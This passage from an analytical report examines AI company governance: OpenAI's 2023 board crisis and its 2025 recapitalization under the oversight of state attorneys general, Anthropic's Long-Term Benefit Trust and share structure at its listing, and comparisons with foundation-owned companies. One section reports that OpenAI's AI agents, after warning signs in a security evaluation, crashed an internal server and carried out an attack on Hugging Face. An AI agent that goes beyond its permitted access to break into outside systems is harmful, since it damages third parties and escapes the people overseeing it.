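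In hindsight, Altman's return looks almost inevitable, and the share sale and Microsoft's computers look like facts the directors could not have missed. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Hindsight would more likely have led him to remember expecting the revolt, which makes his testimony more believable. His expectation doesn't excuse the lack of preparation, but "amateur city" is an easier judgment to make once the staff have signed a letter. Hindsight also affects how the 2018 warnings about Bankman-Fried look now, since a quarrel over reckless trading might have looked like an ordinary startup dispute at the time.

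### What nine cases can support

Nine cases are too few for firm rules. Five of the six official reasons proved at least partly right, if Bankman-Fried's counts as right about the timing. If each reason had an independent 50 percent chance of being at least partly right, five or six would be right about 11 percent of the time. The reasons also weren't independent, because OpenAI gave four of them.

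Six of the nine rows concern OpenAI, and Altman was one of its leaders throughout. The importance of trust may therefore be specific to OpenAI rather than true of AI organizations in general. Several witnesses also appear in more than one dispute, including Sutskever, Brockman and Amodei. Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, helped to bring him back, and later dismissed Zoph at her own company. A mistake about one person's reliability could therefore change several verdicts.

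Musk and OpenAI each quoted the 2017 documents selectively, but they corrected each other because they were in court. Nobody did the same for Stability or Thinking Machines, so an omission there could easily go undetected.

The most serious gap is the crises that never became public. A board may persuade a chief executive to change, or a founder may leave with a generous payment and a promise of silence, without any journalist hearing of it. Gentry and colleagues could look for quiet exits because they started from a list of companies and checked every change of chief executive. No comparable list exists for AI organizations. The public cases probably overrepresent failed confrontations, so they can't show how often boards get their way or how honest companies are about departures that attract no attention.

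### Questions to ask about the next explanation

In the first days of a crisis, readers usually can't test a new explanation, but they can work out how much to believe it for now.

1. Does it explain the decision, its timing or its success?
2. Would the organization have said the same thing if a rival explanation were true? If so, the statement may be accurate and still be no help in choosing between them.
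3. What did the speaker stand to gain or lose, and was the speaker free to criticize? Before May 2024, a friendly farewell from OpenAI could have been the price of someone's equity.
4. Did the speaker see the events? Two accounts that both go back to Murati, or to one unnamed employee, count as one.
5. What did people write before they knew the outcome, and has anyone published the whole document? The missing half of a sentence has mattered more than once.
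6. Who had the votes, and what had changed shortly before?
7. Which record would settle the matter, and who has it?

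## Whether mission-based control can hold

The four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had full legal control of OpenAI, but staff and funders opposed them, and they had to take him back within five days. Legal control still mattered enough that OpenAI later tried to free its business from the charity's control, and two state attorneys general spent about a year reviewing and negotiating the change.

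### OpenAI's plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. OpenAI's charity would turn to projects in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that this would have left the charity with no more power than any other minority shareholder.

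OpenAI argued mainly that it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. In May 2025 it added that capping profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but made less sense with several strong competitors. It also argued that the charity would gain, and later described the charity as "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI’s success".

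The argument about capital is partly convincing. The caps did not stop OpenAI from raising money, since Microsoft had invested billions under them, but OpenAI's costs had grown enormously. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services as part of the eventual deal, about 18 times what Fan and Nguyen say Microsoft had invested. A company with bills of that size has good reason to want ordinary investors. That doesn't mean the charity had to give up control, and OpenAI's value kept rising after the company agreed to leave the charity in charge.

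Opponents objected that the charity would give away things it held for the public, above all the profits beyond the caps and the right to govern AGI. *Not For Private Gain* argued that OpenAI had created its business in 2019 only to pay for the mission and was now treating commercial success as the goal.

The attorneys general had the power to act on such objections. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, for OpenAI's 2025 decision to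 keep the charity in control.

Jennings had an obvious interest in claiming the credit, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI wanted both attorneys general to agree not to oppose the deal. The board did not get its way by dismissing Altman, nor did Musk by suing, but the attorneys general changed OpenAI's plans without winning a vote or a trial.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. The table, based on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows how much the result differed from both the old structure and the original proposal.

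| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Managed the whole business | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints the corporation's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Charity's financial interest | About 2 percent of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant; no caps |
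| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | Not mentioned | No separate right |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival | In OpenAI's charter | Not mentioned | Still in the charter, but not in the corporation's founding certificate |

The most important new rule in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The charity keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend all its meetings.

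This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who only have to balance the public benefit against other interests. But its scope is unclear. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", and the committee's powers come from a September 2024 board resolution and a contract with the corporation, neither of which OpenAI has published. Stopping the release of a dangerous model clearly falls within the rule. Lobbying against regulation probably doesn't, and signing a military contract is harder to classify.

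The charity alone also appoints the corporation's directors. Both the charity and the stockholders can remove them, but the stockholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent, worth $135 billion, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. If votes follow shares, the remaining investors had 47 percent and could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft or the charity. With Microsoft, they would have had 74 percent, and about nine-tenths of those votes would have had to favor removal. The stockholders' power is therefore a weak threat in ordinary times, although a board that dismissed a popular chief executive might well unite them. Even then, the charity would choose the replacements.

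A bigger weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members. When the deal closed, Kolter was the only director of the charity who did not also sit on the corporation's board. If the corporation's directors failed to protect the mission, the decision to dismiss them would fall mostly to the same people. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director serve only the charity, and required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties.

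California's agreement also allows the charity to give up control. The charity keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, which allows time for an objection but doesn't guarantee one.

The warrant entitles the charity to extra shares if the corporation's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed, since the charity's committee must sometimes decide whether to delay products that would raise the share value. Outsiders also can't judge whether the charity got a fair price for the profits it gave up, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the old caps.

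Senator Chris Coons's office praised a solution that kept the charity in charge while giving OpenAI "the flexibility it needs to compete" (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's dismissal is an obvious counterexample, but because it was reversed, it arguably supports Weissman's case more than it weakens it.

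### The first year under the new terms

Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's record in September 2026 against 20 of the commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and potentially noncompliant on three: putting the mission first on safety, giving the charity enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. It presumed compliance on eight others because it found no sign of a breach. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign had opposed the restructuring from the start and was unlikely to be generous, but even it found nothing to object to on the eight commitments where it presumed compliance. A reviewer sympathetic to OpenAI could not have confirmed much more about those eight.

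Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial is the best evidence that the charity's committee has some effect. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. A company that always overrode its charity would not have allowed this. But nobody has published how long the delays were or what they cost, and a company can easily tolerate a short delay to a product that isn't ready.

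The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a harder test of mission-based control. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a security evaluation on June 27 and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

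These decisions fall within the area that the attorneys general reserved for the mission. It is unclear whether the committee lacked information because nobody told it about the earlier warnings, or whether it was told and either failed to act or judged the risk acceptable. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation, but that doesn't settle which of these happened.

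Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the charity employed anyone to help it oversee the corporation. The charity had hired people to give away money, and still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the charity was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been giving his full view of the charity's job. His words are still hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the charity the final say on releases.

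About a month before the deadline, OpenAI had also not named a second director to serve only the charity. The two directors it had added, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The campaign's judgment that oversight looks weak is reasonable on this evidence, but it is less certain that oversight is weak, because the committee may do much of its work in private.

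### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and was never a charity, so it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Its founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give someone other than investors a reason and a means to enforce the company's purpose.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the directors of OpenAI's charity did. The trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors they could elect was to increase gradually. By October 2026 the trust could elect four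 of seven.

The trust's four board seats should have given it a majority, but one was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Jay Kreps resigned in May and that the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. If the board split evenly, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would normally break the tie. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others. The trustees could have filled the seat, so the vacancy shows a lack of urgency more than a lack of power.

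Accounts of the trust's other powers differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. loops finds that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and assumes that the trust would then act through its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under Anthropic's listing documents, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's main power is thus to choose directors, as it was for the members of OpenAI's charity before 2023.

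Stockholders can change the arrangement, but the exact conditions have been hard to establish. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as those powers grew. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's founding certificate and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The size of that majority matters a great deal because a trustee's independence is worth less if the people she supervises can abolish her job.

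### What the listing documents added

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust elects a majority of the board, and gives the founders new powers. A company owned by the seven co-founders would receive a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Investors who buy ordinary shares would share the other 49.9 percent.

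*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the founders' share works. Selling more stock does not dilute it. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. Amazon and Google, which are investors and business partners, mainly hold nonvoting Class N shares.

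The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Without the special share, the other shareholders could easily outvote them. The special share protects the founders equally from investors who might demand quick profits and from investors who think they are being reckless.

Employees also receive Class E shares, which can vote only on limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the structure provides a legal procedure for something like OpenAI's 2023 staff revolt. A vote with known rules is probably better than a weekend of text messages and ultimatums. But the structure makes the trust weakest in a dispute with a popular founder, when its independence would matter most.

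Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. People with this experience may be well suited to judging whether executives are honest and competent, but they would have to rely on others to judge whether a new model was safe to release.

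KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that after the founders' share lapses, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups with three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer can't replace them all at once. If someone outside the trust obtains its special stock, the directors must still follow the company's public benefit provisions. The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. It seems odd to use the trust's independence to justify relaxing another independence rule.

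### The pause commitment and the statement against Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on could make the world less safe.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

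Anthropic's listing documents support part of the accusation. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also reads Anthropic as answering demands for a slower pace by agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, while holding that anything more is useful only if the whole industry takes part.

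Anthropic could be right about this. If one company's pause only moves customers and researchers to its competitors, it does the company serious harm and achieves little. This reasoning is also convenient for a company, because it allows the company to continue however great the danger, as long as another does too. Anthropic accepted a commercial cost for caution when it held back Claude in 2022, but the cost was far smaller then.

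This episode provides little evidence about the trust, because trustees would have let the new policy pass whether they agreed with it or disagreed but had no influence. Anthropic's stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, can justify either pausing or continuing. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports experts' view that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its public benefit. So a mission can stop constraining a company even when nobody overrides the people who guard it, because they may come to accept the company's interpretation of it.

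### Whether staff and money always win

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued in 2023 that unusual corporate structures would not keep the profit motive out of AI companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, makes a related argument. On this view, an AI company depends on researchers who can resign, investors who can refuse to buy shares and partners who supply its computers. A purpose clause binds the directors but none of these people. When pursuing the purpose becomes expensive enough, they leave or threaten to, and the directors give in.

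OpenAI's crisis is the strongest evidence for this, because the staff, Thrive and Microsoft together defeated directors who had the legal advantage. Financial pressure has grown since then. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion, apparently on a broader count, against $131 billion on hand. Anthropic can pay these bills only by selling much more AI or raising much more money, whatever its trustees prefer.

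But OpenAI's employees revolted over the removal of their chief executive. Employees may follow a chief executive they like and still accept a delayed product, and Kolter testified that nobody resisted his committee's delays. Staff don't always side with investors either. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed the 2026 petition for slower development. If enough of them threatened to resign over an unsafe release, they would give the charity more leverage.

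The pending share sale also made that week in 2023 unusual. Anthropic's employees own publicly traded shares, which they can sell subject to any restrictions. They no longer need a particular investor to complete a purchase, but they can watch the share price fall within minutes of a board decision. It is hard to say which arrangement puts more pressure on directors.

Defenders of mission-based control reply that OpenAI's directors lost because of poor execution. Nobody can show that a better-prepared board would have won, but one failure is not enough evidence to conclude that every board will lose.

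Defenders also argue that legal duties affect decisions long before anyone revolts. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors might have distrusted Musk but could not refuse his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. That would have allowed them to refuse, but they could still have decided that accepting the high offer served everyone best.

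The few listed public benefit corporations are not much help as precedents. They include the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which are far smaller than Anthropic and rarely have to withhold their best product to serve their purposes. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. After Anthropic's filing, Tallarita returned to this issue with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, which discusses what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit.

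### The example of foundation-owned companies

Northern Europe has a longer record of charities and foundations controlling large businesses. The best-known example is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of the company's shares but has about 77 percent of the votes. In October 2025, after a dispute over how quickly to change the board, the company's chairman and six other directors announced they would leave, and the foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the company. The company's staff and investors did not reverse the decision.

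Research on Danish companies also suggests that foundation ownership can last. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. A business can therefore succeed for decades under a controlling owner that has no personal shareholders.

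Novo Nordisk differs from AI companies in several ways that weaken the comparison. It can pay for its factories and research from its own profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on huge amounts of outside capital. Novo Nordisk's researchers usually can't take a medicine to a competitor, because patents protect it. Most importantly, many foundations that own companies exist partly to keep those companies healthy. The research shows that a foundation can be a patient owner, but does not show that it will make a company give up profits to protect outsiders. In the 2025 dispute, the foundation wanted faster changes after the company's share price fell, which is roughly what an impatient investor would have wanted.

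*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that companies performed better financially when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation's board and the company the foundation owned, for example when different people sat on the two boards. This correlation doesn't prove that distance caused the better performance. But the paper's explanation, that separate directors behave more like real owners, applies equally to supervising safety. By that standard, OpenAI's two nearly identical boards are a poor design.

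### Comparing the remedies

Diversified funding would have helped both the researchers who relied on FTX's money and the OpenAI directors who relied on Microsoft's computers. Anthropic has several large backers, so none of them has as much leverage over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI. Having several backers protects an organization if one of them fails or makes threats, but it does not reduce the pressure that comes from their shared interest in returns.

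Directors also can't act on problems they never hear about, a weakness that whistleblower protection addresses. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, bars companies from punishing certain safety employees for reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers able to act. It may not cover the disputed contacts of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, because they were accused of sharing information with an outside evaluator. Protecting reports to a charity's safety committee or trustees would be a natural addition.

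Disclosure takes little effort and makes the other remedies work better. Anthropic published a full description of its share classes only when it wanted to sell stock to the public, although people affected by its technology had an interest in that information much earlier. OpenAI could publish the contract that defines its safety committee's powers, along with the dates of the two delays and the reasons for them, leaving out technical details. Disclosure doesn't force anyone to behave differently, though. Buyers bought Anthropic's shares even though the company had warned in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

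Enforcement by regulators has the best record so far, because it preserved the charity's control when OpenAI had planned to end it. California can take a dispute over the agreement to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. But the attorney general's office wrote that it had relied solely on information and representations from OpenAI. An elected attorney general may also hesitate to confront one of the state's largest employers, and the agreement mentions the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings. Charity regulators have no similar power over Anthropic. Not For Private Gain notes that when no charity controls a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can take action if the company grossly disregards its mission.

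Independent staff for the directors would be the easiest improvement, and the evidence from 2023 suggests they would be worth the money. OpenAI's directors acted on a memo that was largely secondhand. A few investigators and technical experts could have interviewed the people involved, told the directors which accusations the evidence supported, and given them findings to show employees on Friday. They could also read incident reports, such as the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, without waiting for an executive to mention them.

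OpenAI's charity can get staff without the corporation's approval. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the corporation must provide the people and resources the charity reasonably needs, free of charge, and the charity's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Employees borrowed from the corporation would have to think about their future there, so the charity should hire at least some staff of its own. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. A team of 20 people costing $1 million each would take at most 2 percent of that budget.
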